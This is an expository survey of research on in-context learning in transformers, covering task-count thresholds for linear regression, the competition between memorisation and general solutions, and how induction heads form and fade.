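In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) study stochastic gradient descent on T tasks, with one prompt per task and one pass through the data. They also train the merged matrix directly, so the loss is convex and has no saddle points. The learning rate starts below a fixed limit and falls over time.

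Their theorem bounds how far the error after T steps exceeds the lowest error the layer can reach. One part of the bound is the error that gradient descent would still have after T steps on the population loss, and it shrinks exponentially. The other part comes from having seen only T tasks, and is of order

(label variance) × D_eff / T_eff

where T_eff = T/log T and D_eff, the effective dimension, is

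D_eff = Σᵢ Σⱼ min(1, (T_eff γ λᵢ λ̃ⱼ)²)

Here γ is the initial learning rate, λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along direction i, and λ̃ⱼ is the mean squared component along direction j of the prompt's average of yx. Each pair (i, j) corresponds to one weight in the matrix. A weight counts fully only if training lasts long enough to move it substantially, so directions with very little variance hardly count.

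In the worst case, when all directions have equal variance and T is large, D_eff is d², and the bound is of order d²/T up to logarithms. If each direction has half the variance of the one before, and T is much larger than N³, the bound is of order

(N² + log² T_eff) / T_eff

which doesn't contain d at all. For N = 10 and T = 100,000, this is about 0.02, up to a constant factor, whether the inputs have a hundred dimensions or a million.

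Lu and colleagues need a number of tasks proportional to d, while the worst-case bound from Wu and colleagues has d². The results differ because Wu and colleagues use each task in exactly one prompt, so T counts both tasks and prompts. Their d² corresponds to the number of prompts P in the calculation by Lu and colleagues, who count tasks and prompts separately and find that tasks can repeat. In 100 dimensions, a few hundred distinct tasks may be enough, but they have to appear in tens of thousands of different prompts.

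The answers also differ in form because they use different mathematics. Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound that holds for any finite d and any input covariance, but it omits constant factors and can't be used to locate a threshold. Lu and colleagues give the exact error curve, but only for inputs with equal variance in every direction and in the limit of large d. The bound also has no peak at d² prompts, because a single pass with limited step sizes doesn't fit every training label exactly, whereas Lu and colleagues assume an exact fit.

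Wu and colleagues also compare the fully trained layer with ridge regression, assuming that the signal in the labels isn't much stronger than the noise. If test prompts are about as long as training prompts, the layer's error beyond the label noise is within a constant factor of the best possible. The gap can be large when test prompts are much shorter. For example, if the input variances fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, this error is about √(N/M) times that of ridge regression, where N is the length of the training prompts and M is the length of the test prompt. With test prompts a hundred times shorter than training prompts, it is about ten times as large.

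### The path of training on a few prompts

Neither calculation shows how the error on new tasks changes while a layer fits a fixed set of prompts. Bai and Huang solve this for gradient flow on P prompts, each with its own task. Their layer has d(d + 1) trainable weights, and certain combinations of these evolve independently, at the exponential rates described earlier. Starting from zero, combination i follows

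zᵢ(t) = (1 − e^(−hᵢt)) bᵢ/hᵢ

where hᵢ is the curvature of the loss along it and bᵢ measures how strongly the training labels pull on it.

They tested the solution with d = 10, N = 100 and a small penalty on large weights. With P = 100, the error on new tasks fell throughout training. With P = 10, the training error quickly approached zero while the error on new tasks rose. This layer's weights started at zero, so it answered 0 to every prompt before training, and it ended up less accurate on new tasks than if it had kept doing so.

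The ten extra weights that multiply the prompt's average squared label are probably part of the explanation. This average is the same for the tasks w and −w, whose correct labels are opposite, so it gives no information about the sign of the answer. But ten such weights are enough to fit ten training labels.

A few prompts determine only a small part of the matrix. Without the extra weights and the penalty, the loss has zero curvature along d² − P combinations of weights, which is 90 out of 100 for P = 10 and d = 10. Gradient descent leaves these combinations at their starting values, although predictions on new tasks depend on them.

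As P approaches d², the last flat directions disappear, but some of the new curvatures are tiny. In simulations at P = d², the smallest was about 10⁻⁷. Dividing by such a small hᵢ can make the final weight very large, which produces the peak in the error that Lu and colleagues predict. Training would take a time of order 10⁷ to reach that weight, so stopping earlier avoids most of this extra error, an effect that a calculation of the end point alone leaves out.

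The solution requires the eigenvalues of the actual training data, so it predicts individual runs accurately but gives no simple formula for the number of tasks needed. Like Wu and colleagues, Bai and Huang use one prompt per task, so they can't separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the number of prompts. In their small models, the error on new tasks relative to the training error fell sharply as P grew, and larger input dimensions required more prompts. They don't take the limit of large d, so this drop isn't a phase transition in the strict sense.

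Their work builds on *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (Li, Bai and Huang, 2025), which treats the weights as interacting particles. The training data set the strength of the interactions, and the loss acts as the energy. With d = 10 and N = 100, the block of weights that compares inputs came close to the identity matrix after training on 1,000 prompts, but not after training on 10.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to training getting trapped in several local minima. Their model can't have several, because a quadratic loss with a penalty has exactly one minimum. The separate valleys in their plot come from projecting 121 weights onto two dimensions. The flat directions that Bai and Huang analyse are a better explanation, and the earlier paper also mentions them.

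### Tasks that share a subspace

The training tasks in these calculations vary equally in all directions, apart from chance differences, but in practice tasks often share structure. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2025) places all k training tasks in a random r-dimensional subspace, where r is the rank of the task family, and calculates the error of the trained linear layer for large d.

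A layer cannot learn the subspace if each training prompt reveals its task vector exactly. Suppose d = 2 and every training task has the form (a, 0). The layer then always receives (a, 0), so the weights that read the second entry are always multiplied by zero. They have no effect on the training loss and keep their random starting values. At test time, a prompt with finitely many examples gives an estimate with some noise in the second entry, and the random weights pass that noise on to the prediction.

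When the training prompts contain finitely many examples, the second entry is noisy during training too. Any weight on it then adds to the loss, so training drives that weight to zero. Takanami and colleagues show that finite prompts act like a penalty on large weights, with strength proportional to d/N.

They confirmed this by gradient descent with d = 40, 60 distinct tasks and 2,400 training prompts. With exact task vectors, the error on new tasks from the subspace did not fall for any r below 40. With finite prompts, the error fell as the prompts became longer. The penalty weakens as N grows, but even a weak penalty removes the useless weights by the end of training. A weaker penalty takes longer because the loss is flatter in those directions.

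In the second result, the k stored tasks span the whole subspace if k is at least r, and only part of it otherwise. The table applies the formulas to d = 40, k = 20, 6,400 very long training prompts, noiseless labels and 160 examples per test prompt. Errors are percentages of the label variance.

| rank r | stored tasks | new tasks from the subspace | new tasks from all 40 dimensions |
|--|--|--|--|
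| 10 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 89% |
| 20 | 14.6% | 14.6% | 73% |
| 30 | 14.6% | 53% | 73% |
| 40 | 14.6% | 73% | 73% |

Up to r = 20, the layer does as well on new tasks from the subspace as on stored ones. Above that, it misses the directions that the 20 tasks don't cover, and the error on new tasks rises steeply. The error is continuous at r = k, but its slope jumps there. The number of training tasks needed to solve new tasks from the same subspace therefore depends on r, not on d. For tasks from all directions, the smaller of r and k limits performance, so a lower rank makes the layer less useful outside its subspace.

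The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which includes a step that mathematicians haven't justified in general. It again describes only the end of training. Its predictions matched simulations of linear attention. A softmax layer with d = 20 also did better on stored tasks and on new tasks from the subspace as the rank fell, but its performance didn't change sharply at r = k. On tasks from all directions, it did worse than guessing. Takanami and colleagues suggest that the transition might become visible with longer training prompts, but they did not test this.

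## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks and the length of training

A standard transformer with several layers can learn to recognise individual stored tasks, which a single layer of linear attention cannot do. Experiments with small transformers show when training leads to this kind of memorisation and when it leads to a more general solution.

### The number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained eight-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture and internal vectors of 128 numbers. Each prompt held up to 16 examples of a linear task in eight dimensions, with label noise of variance 0.25. Before training, they drew k task vectors from N(0, I), with k up to 2²⁰ (about a million). Each prompt combined one of these tasks with fresh inputs and noise. A standard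 run used 128 million prompts, so with 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, each task appeared in about 7,800 of them.

The experiments compared each network with the two ideal predictors from the previous section, the dMMSE estimator (which averages the stored tasks) and ridge regression. They measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and each ideal predictor's, on both training tasks and new ones.

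With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the dMMSE estimator, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, its performance moved towards that of ridge regression. At 2¹⁵ tasks it matched ridge regression on new tasks, while the dMMSE estimator still did much worse. Matching the dMMSE estimator instead would have given the transformer a lower training loss.

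The transformer may do well on new tasks because it stores all the training tasks imprecisely, which would blur them into something like a continuous distribution. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each stored task in the dMMSE estimator with a small normal distribution around it. Even with the best width, the estimator did worse than the transformer on new tasks.

They define the task diversity threshold by the effect of extra training data. Below the threshold, more prompts per task move the network away from ridge regression and towards the dMMSE estimator. Above it, more prompts move the network closer to ridge regression, even though they come from the same limited set of tasks. The threshold lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, whether the researchers added prompts by doubling the batch size or the number of steps. Several changes moved it:

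| change | threshold |
|--|--|
| smaller network (four layers, vectors of 64 numbers) | falls to about 2^11.5, or 2,900 tasks |
| 8, 16 or 32 input dimensions, in a larger network | about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ or 2¹⁶ tasks |
| stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | falls, but predictions get worse |
| more layers in the smaller network | rises |
| wider vectors | rises in the smaller network, no change in the standard one |

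The effect of network size suggests that a larger network can memorise more tasks, so it needs more training tasks to learn the general solution instead.

The thresholds in the table are proportional to the input dimension d, which agrees with the calculation by Lu and colleagues. But all three equal 2,048 tasks per dimension, whereas linear attention has its transition at about one. The transition for linear attention depends on having enough tasks to span every direction, while Raventós and colleagues measured how many tasks it takes before further training stops favouring memorisation. Even when trained on far fewer tasks than the threshold, their transformers did much better than the dMMSE estimator on new tasks.

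### A general solution that appears and then fades

The length of training also matters. Raventós and colleagues followed their smaller network through training and found that, with few tasks, its predictions first approached ridge regression and later moved away. The time of closest approach grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so it about doubled when the number of tasks quadrupled. Above the threshold, the network kept approaching ridge regression for as long as they trained it, up to two million steps.

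Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, mapped this behaviour for a different kind of task, based on Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each of their chains has ten states and its own table of transition probabilities, which defines the task. They drew a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains, then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in new 512-state sequences generated from those chains.

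Four methods account for most of what these transformers do:

| | uses the frequencies of single states | uses the frequencies of transitions |
|--|--|--|
| compares the prompt with stored chains | unigram retrieval | bigram retrieval |
| estimates frequencies from the prompt alone | unigram inference | bigram inference |

For example, suppose a chain has two states, A and B, and the prompt is A B A B A B A B A. Unigram inference gives B a probability of 4/9, or 44%, because four of the nine states are B. Bigram inference counts only the states that followed A, since A is the last state in the prompt. B followed A all four times. After adding one to each state's count to allow for chance, bigram inference gives B a probability of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%. This method works best on new chains, but bigram retrieval is the most accurate on the training chains.

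Park and colleagues used two tests to identify which method a network was using. In one, they shuffled the states in the prompt, which preserves the frequency of each state but destroys the transitions. A large change in the predictions shows that the network relies on transitions. In the other, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains. If so, the network was using stored chains. The two tests divided the combinations of task count and training time into four regions, and comparing the networks directly with the four methods confirmed the division.

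With 128 training chains, the error on both training and new chains dropped sharply after about 600 steps, when bigram inference appeared. The error on new chains then began to rise again, while the network kept improving on the training chains. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning fades similarly in image-label tasks.

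The network can learn the general solution, bigram inference, first because it requires less storage. Inference only has to count transitions in the prompt, whereas bigram retrieval also has to store 90 independent probabilities for every chain, or 11,520 for 128 chains. But retrieval gives a lower training loss once learned. A sequence of 512 states contains each of the 100 possible transitions only about five times on average, so estimates from counts stay noisy, while recognising a stored chain takes far fewer observations. As gradient descent keeps lowering the training loss, the network slowly shifts towards retrieval.

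To follow this shift, Park and colleagues approximated each network's predictions with a weighted average of the four methods' predictions. They fitted the weights only on sequences from training chains, yet the same weights predicted how the error on new chains would fall and rise. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition tables from the network's feed-forward neurons after the network returned to retrieval, but not while bigram inference dominated.

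The phases depend on the design of the network and the data. When the network's internal vectors were four times as wide, bigram inference appeared only with 16 times as many chains. With two states instead of ten, each chain has only two independent probabilities to store, and bigram inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this competition into a formula. They treat a network's prediction as a mixture,

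prediction = p · (memorising prediction) + (1 − p) · (general prediction)

where p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and, after t training steps on k tasks,

η = γ t^(1−α) ΔL(k) − ΔC(k)

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average training loss is than the general predictor's. ΔC is how much more complex the memorising predictor is. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data that each predictor needs, then raised the smallest file size to the power β. The memorising predictor's file includes all the stored tasks, so it grows with k. The researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ to the network's predictions.

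Suppose, purely for illustration, that α = 0.5, the complexity term is 4, and the loss term has reached 1 after 1,000 steps:

| training steps | loss term | η | weight on the memorising predictor |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1,000 | 1 | −3 | 5% |
| 16,000 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 49,000 | 7 | 3 | 95% |

If more tasks doubled the complexity term and left ΔL unchanged, the halfway point would move from 16,000 to 64,000 steps. In practice, adding tasks also shrinks ΔL, which delays the switch further. The formula therefore predicts that the switching time grows faster than the number of tasks, as it did in the trained networks.

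Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification task, and a task called balls and urns, in which the network estimates the mix of colours in an urn from a sequence of draws. They used 72 combinations of settings, each with 11 training runs. The average R² was 0.97 for linear regression, the average agreement 0.92 for classification, and the average rank correlation 0.97 for balls and urns. Networks with wider feed-forward layers had a smaller fitted β, which means a lower penalty for complexity.

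The close fit covers only sequences from training tasks, and it depends on the assumption that two known predictors are enough. In three classification settings, the researchers also had to multiply the general predictor's code size by five to get a good match.

They dispute the claim that networks above the diversity threshold only get closer to ridge regression as they train. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but they approached the memorising one faster. Longer training might therefore still end in memorisation. But Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of about 2,900 tasks even in their smaller network, so runs with 512 tasks do not directly test that claim.

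### Predicting the switch without fitted constants

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the amount of data needed for each solution in the balls-and-urns setting. They describe it as documents about k topics, where each topic is a probability distribution over V words. For n documents of T words, the best possible learner's excess loss over a predictor that knows all the topics is about

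k(V − 1) / (2nT)

With 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, the excess is 62/n, where n is the number of documents, so about 620 documents bring it down to 0.1. With ten times as many topics, it takes ten times as many documents to reach the same excess. The general solution is a linear map from word counts to predictions, which has about V² = 1,024 numbers however many topics there are, while the specialised solution requires 15,872. With enough topics, the general solution therefore appears first, and the period before memorisation gets longer as topics are added. One-layer transformers followed both predicted scales with no fitted constants.

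Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for linear regression. They replaced the transformer with kernel regression, which compares a new prompt with the training prompts using a fixed measure of similarity. As the number of training prompts grows, this method learns the memorising predictor piece by piece, starting with the simplest polynomial terms, and reaches the general solution partway through. It first learns the average training task. Then it learns terms that multiply a label, an example input and the query, which together approximate ridge regression. Higher terms then move its estimate towards the nearest training task.

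Linear attention can compute only the terms that multiply a label, an input and the query, so it never reaches the last stage. The higher terms depend on how the training tasks differ from a normal distribution. When Turnbull and Simon removed some of these differences without changing the number of tasks, transformers took substantially longer to memorise. This suggests that adding tasks helps partly because a larger random sample is closer to a normal distribution.

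### The spread of tasks

A large number of tasks may still cover only a small part of the task space. Goddard and colleagues varied the number of tasks and their coverage separately in the experiment described in the first section, where training tasks come from a cap on a ten-dimensional sphere. They trained 480 transformers, with caps extending between 15° and 180° from the pole and between 4 and 2,048 training tasks. Networks trained on few tasks failed on new tasks both inside and outside the cap. Those trained on many tasks solved new tasks inside the cap, and also outside it if the cap was wide enough.

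The change to general success came at about 120° in both three and ten dimensions, so the fraction of the sphere that the cap covers can't alone explain it. A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions but only 75% in three. A 105° cap in ten dimensions covers 78% and is not enough. Networks with two, three and ten layers all changed at about the same angle.

The angle varies with the setup, however. It rose to about 135° with label noise and in a classification task, and was about 60° in one version of a nonlinear task. No theory yet explains these values.

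Specialising helped when the prompt had only a few examples. Networks trained on a narrow cap then did better than least squares on tasks inside it, because they had learned where the task vector was likely to be.

### Inside the weights

The experiments described so far mostly compare predictions, but two networks can make the same predictions in different ways. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internal computations of two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains. They replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed.

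Bigram inference relied on an induction head, a circuit that spans both attention layers. The first layer copies information about each state into the position after it. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed them.

Bigram retrieval used a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first feed-forward layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the second attention layer averages these codes into a single task vector. The last feed-forward layer combines the task vector with the current state to produce the prediction. When the researchers inserted the task vector from a chain B sequence while the network processed a chain A sequence, the network predicted according to chain B. This is stronger evidence than a match between predictions because it shows that the task vector controls the output.

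When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them before an induction head could form. An induction head takes the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising takes longer as chains are added. Near 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Slowing down the induction head's training roughly doubled this threshold, and giving the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised it tenfold. Both results support the explanation that the network ends up using whichever circuit forms faster.

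The other limit, at about 7,000 chains, seems to depend on capacity. Between the two limits, the network first learns the general solution, and memorisation eventually replaces it. The delay before this replacement grows steeply near 7,000 chains, and above that number the network should keep the general solution indefinitely. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from the measured delays, and another estimate gave about 5,000. In a simplified model of the circuit, the limit depended mainly on the size of the task vector and the depth of the layer that decodes it.

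A capacity limit would reconcile the earlier results and explain why larger networks need more tasks. Memorisation could take very long, as Wurgaft and colleagues predict, and still never happen beyond a certain number of tasks, as Raventós and colleagues proposed.

A transformer can memorise its training tasks without completely losing the general solution. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), a three-block transformer first improved on new regression tasks and then got worse. Projecting its weights onto directions that strongly affect its outputs recovered about half of the lost performance, but made the model worse on the memorised tasks.

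### Agreement with the calculations, and the limits of made-up tasks

The experiments support the calculations on several points. More training tasks narrow the gap in performance between stored and new tasks, and the number needed grows in proportion to the input dimension. Gu and colleagues saw this gap narrow when they raised the number of tasks from 24 to 192 with 24-dimensional inputs. The networks of Goddard and colleagues also learned in stages when trained on a narrow cap. They first used only the component of each input in the direction of the cap's centre, much as linear attention learns its strongest directions first.

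Calculations based on linear attention differ from the experiments mainly late in training. Linear attention can get worse at new tasks by overfitting a small set of prompts, as Bai and Huang showed, but it cannot switch to recognising individual tasks. The calculations therefore do not predict the later loss of the general solution. The failures outside narrow caps are another difference.

Most of these experiments test the model on new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. Even the tasks in the caps all have the same form. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-2 model on kinds of function that were absent from training, and the model performed poorly. It behaved as if it were fitting a function of a kind seen in training to the examples in the prompt. A network trained on far more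 linear tasks than the diversity threshold can therefore still fail on a task of another form.

The thresholds also cannot be applied to language models. In these experiments, all tasks are equally common, each appears in many prompts, and the researchers know the ideal predictors in advance. For a language model, researchers have no count of the training tasks and no known memorising predictor to compare it with, so they cannot tell from a good answer to a new prompt which side of a threshold the model is on.

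## Experiments on how copying circuits form and fade

In the proofs about matching examples, each label shares a column with its input, so a single attention layer can find the match and read off the label. In ordinary text, and in most of the experiments below, an item and its label occupy separate positions. The network must first attach each label to its item, and transformers typically do this with an induction head, the two-layer circuit that Gibson and colleagues found in networks trained on Markov chains. (Strictly, the name refers to the attention head in the second layer, but researchers also use it for the whole circuit.)

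### The two steps of the circuit

In the prompt A 0 B 1 A, A and B are items, 0 and 1 are their labels, and the last A is the query.

| position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| own content | A | 0 | B | 1 | A |
| copy added by the first layer | none | A | 0 | B | 1 |

In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and copies that position's content into a separate part of its own vector. Position 2 then holds the label 0 and the information that A came before it. The second layer compares the query with these stored copies. The query matches the copy at position 2, so the layer attends there and copies that position's own content, 0, to the output.

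The weights only need to encode "attend one position back", "compare" and "copy", and none of these operations depends on A being paired with 0. The same circuit therefore gives 1 for the prompt A 1 B 0 A, even if training never paired A with 1. It can also handle a new item, as long as the comparison works for that item and the output layer can produce the label.

Olsson and colleagues (2022, Transformer Circuits Thread) found that language models gain most of their in-context learning ability during a short stretch of training, just as induction heads form. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the gain in ability shifted too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) places this stretch between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or word pieces) of training text. It also cautions that removing an induction head from a trained model shows only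 that the model needs the head, not that the head's formation caused the ability. Small networks allow more direct tests of how the circuit forms.

### Why the circuit appears suddenly

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) trained a network with two single-head attention layers followed by a classifier. Each prompt contained eight items, each with one of 32 possible labels, and then a query from the same class as at least one of them. To study the jump in accuracy, Reddy included many training prompts with new classes and random labels, which only in-context learning can solve.

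Accuracy first rose slowly, as the network learned to guess among the eight labels in the prompt instead of all 32, which raises the chance of a correct guess from about 3% to 12.5%. Accuracy then jumped to nearly 100%, at the same moment that the first layer began to attend to the previous position and the second to the correct label.

A small model of the circuit explains the jump. Let β be the strength of the first layer's attention to the previous position, and ξ the strength of the second layer's matching. With N items in the prompt, the attention on the correct label is

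e^y / (e^y + 2N), where y = ξ · e^β / (e^β + N)

For N = 8, this gives:

| β | ξ | attention on the correct label |
|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 0 | 6 | 11% |
| 5 | 6 | 95% |

Either layer achieves little without the other, so the gradients for both are small at the start. Both layers also depend on the classifier, because attending to the correct label lowers the loss only if the classifier can recognise that label. The effects of these parts multiply, as they do in the plateaus of linear attention.

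The early guessing phase helps training leave this plateau. In Reddy's model, the only nonzero gradient at the start trains the classifier to recognise the labels in the prompt, and its size is

(L − N) / (L(2N + 1))

for L possible labels. If L = N and every label appears once in the prompt, this gradient is zero, because guessing among the labels in the prompt is no better than guessing among all labels. Reddy tested this case with eight labels. Only two of six runs learned the in-context solution, and the others settled on a worse one.

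### Testing the parts during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested the parts of the circuit directly by fixing some of a network's internal signals at their ideal values throughout training. Each prompt contains two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a query image from one of the two classes. There are 50 classes and five labels, and the labels given to the classes change at random from prompt to prompt, so memorising them doesn't help. A two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers first stayed at 50% accuracy, choosing between the two labels in the prompt, then jumped to 99.99%. It also did well on 100 new classes and on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training.

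For the network's strongest induction head, fixing different parts had these effects:

| what the researchers fixed | how the loss fell |
|--|--|
| nothing | a plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| first-layer attention to the previous position | much the same |
| the whole first layer | a plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| copying the label to the output | a short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
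| the first layer and copying | an almost smooth decline |
| the first layer and matching | a smooth decline |

The sudden drop therefore comes from three parts that have to develop together: the first layer, the matching and the copying. The matching and the copying each develop smoothly once the other two parts are in place. Earlier explanations focused on the first two parts and treated copying as easy. But when Singh and colleagues increased the number of labels, the circuit formed later because the copying took much longer to learn, while the matching did not. Increasing the number of classes also delayed the circuit, but by slowing the matching rather than the copying.

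The network also formed more induction heads than it needed. It reached about 98% accuracy with only the strongest head, and also with only the remaining heads. Removing any other single head had almost no effect, which could wrongly suggest that those heads did nothing. Networks trained with only one second-layer head still learned the task, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore speed up training, even though the finished network can do without most of them.

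In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the prompt length in a minimal task. They also proved that training a modified transformer on this task changes the weights only within a 19-dimensional subspace. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head.

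### Data that favour copying

In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the labels changed with every prompt, so the network had to use the prompt. Words in natural language keep much the same meaning from one text to the next, yet language models still learn in context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* which properties of the data encourage in-context learning when memorising would also work.

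The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each prompt had eight labelled images and a query, and every character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" prompts, the query's character appeared three times among the examples, as did one other character, so the model couldn't find the answer by picking the most common label. The other prompts contained randomly chosen characters.

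After training a 12-layer transformer, the researchers tested in-context and in-weight learning separately. To test in-context learning, they took two characters absent from training, labelled them 0 and 1 at random, and gave four examples of each. To test in-weight learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the examples.

A larger share of bursty prompts improved in-context learning and weakened in-weight learning. With 90% of prompts bursty, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and rotating and reflecting the images to make 12,800 classes strengthened it further. With more classes, each one appears less often, which slows memorising, while every bursty prompt still gives the network practice in matching. The network needed both bursts and many classes to learn in context.

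Two other changes had the same effect. One gave each character several possible labels but used only one of them within each prompt. The other made the images of each character more varied, which made matching harder but made memorising even harder. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one position at a time, never did better than chance on the in-context test, even with the same data and number of weights as the transformers.

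In most of these experiments, a network either memorised classes or learned them from the prompt, but an uneven distribution of classes allowed it to do both. Chan and colleagues gave the r-th most common class a frequency proportional to 1/r^α (a Zipf distribution). With 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up 0.08% of the data if α = 0, 29% if α = 1 and 94% if α = 2. At α = 1, which is close to the value for many natural languages, the network memorised the ten most common classes and could still learn new classes from the prompt. At higher values, in-context learning declined because rare classes contributed too little to the training loss.

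Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a simple formula combining batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. The formation of induction heads also depends strongly on how often pairs of neighbouring words repeat and how reliably the second word follows the first.

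### Losing the ability in longer training

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps. They made every training prompt bursty, so in-context learning was always enough to find the answer. In-context learning still peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling and in-weight learning slowly improved. A falling training loss therefore doesn't show that a network is keeping its ability to handle new pairings.

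Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the decline, but adding more classes slowed it. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, 12,800 classes of 20 images gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 classes of 160 images. A Zipf distribution with α = 1 postponed both the peak and the decline, but with α = 2 the network never learned in context. In-context learning also faded, and sooner, when the researchers replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMa models.

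In-context learning declined more gently in models with wider internal vectors. In separate tests, wider vectors consistently improved in-weight learning but not in-context learning, so the benefit probably came from the two kinds of learning competing less for space in the network. A penalty on large weights prevented the decline throughout the training runs. Penalising only the feed-forward layers or the image encoder also helped, but penalising only the attention layers did not. This suggests that the penalty helps mainly by hindering memorisation.

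### A race between matching and memorising

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) explains both the rise and the fall of copying circuits with a simpler model. Each item shares a position with its label, which is +1 or −1, so one attention layer is enough to find the match. A feed-forward network memorises the labels of K training items, and the model adds the outputs of the feed-forward network and the attention layer.

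The attention layer has two strengths, β for matching and w for the copied label. From a small start, they follow

dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/N) w e^β

where N is the number of examples in the prompt, c₂ is a number between 0 and 1, and c measures how much of the error the memorising part has not yet removed. At first c is about ½, and it falls as memorisation proceeds. If it reaches zero too soon, matching stops developing, because no error remains to drive it.

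The total error needed to learn matching, summed over training, is proportional to the prompt length N. In separate measurements, the total error available before memorisation finishes grew as K^0.7, where K is the number of training items. The number of items needed for matching to develop before memorisation finishes should therefore grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. The measured exponent in trained one-layer transformers was 1.41. Doubling the prompt length thus requires about 2.7 times as many training items.

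With 100 examples per prompt, this threshold was about 10,000 items. The networks memorised the labels when there were fewer items and learned to match when there were more. Near the threshold, runs with different random starting weights ended up either memorising or matching, with few in between. The feed-forward network could memorise at least 50,000 items, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the switch. For Markov chains, as the previous section described, speed and capacity set separate limits.

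Whether a run learns in context also depends on a hint in the labels. When the labels in a prompt are random, the query's label is slightly more likely to be the one that is more common in the prompt, which pushes w in the right direction. When Nguyen and Reddy removed this hint by including equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels, many more runs failed to learn in context. In Reddy's earlier task, learning also became unreliable without a crude shortcut to start it off.

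Once the network can match, the loss is approximately

C e^(−w) + λw²/2

where C is a measure of the memorising part's remaining error and λ is the strength of a penalty on w. The best w satisfies w e^w = C/λ. With λ = 0.001, it is about 5.2 when C = 1, but only 1.7 when C = 0.01 and 0.09 when C = 0.0001. As memorisation slowly continues, the copied label becomes less useful and the penalty shrinks w towards zero. Without a penalty, w keeps growing and the ability doesn't fade.

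Nguyen and Reddy saw fading only when they penalised the attention layer's weights more heavily than the feed-forward network's. This seems to contradict the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues, where a penalty prevented fading. The results differ partly because Singh and colleagues got this effect by penalising the feed-forward layers. But Singh's networks also lost the ability to learn from the prompt with no penalty at all, which the simple model can't explain.

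### Competition with shared parts

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* found that the two methods may also share parts. Its experiments used 12,800 character classes with fixed labels, two labelled images per prompt and a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. After in-context learning faded, the network used a mixed method that depended on both its weights and the prompt, rather than simply memorising every answer.

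Suppose training always labels character X as 24 and character Y as 25. A test prompt swaps them, labelling X as 25 and Y as 24, and then asks about X. Early in training, the network gives 25, the label next to X in the prompt. Later it gives 24, the label it learned for X, but only because 24 appears somewhere in the prompt. If that learned label is missing from the prompt, the network barely does better than chance.

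This later method reuses the second layer of the induction circuit. Only the first layer changes, from attending to the previous position to attending to the current one. When the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, the network's behaviour hardly changed, except in versions from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the switch between methods stopped at that point.

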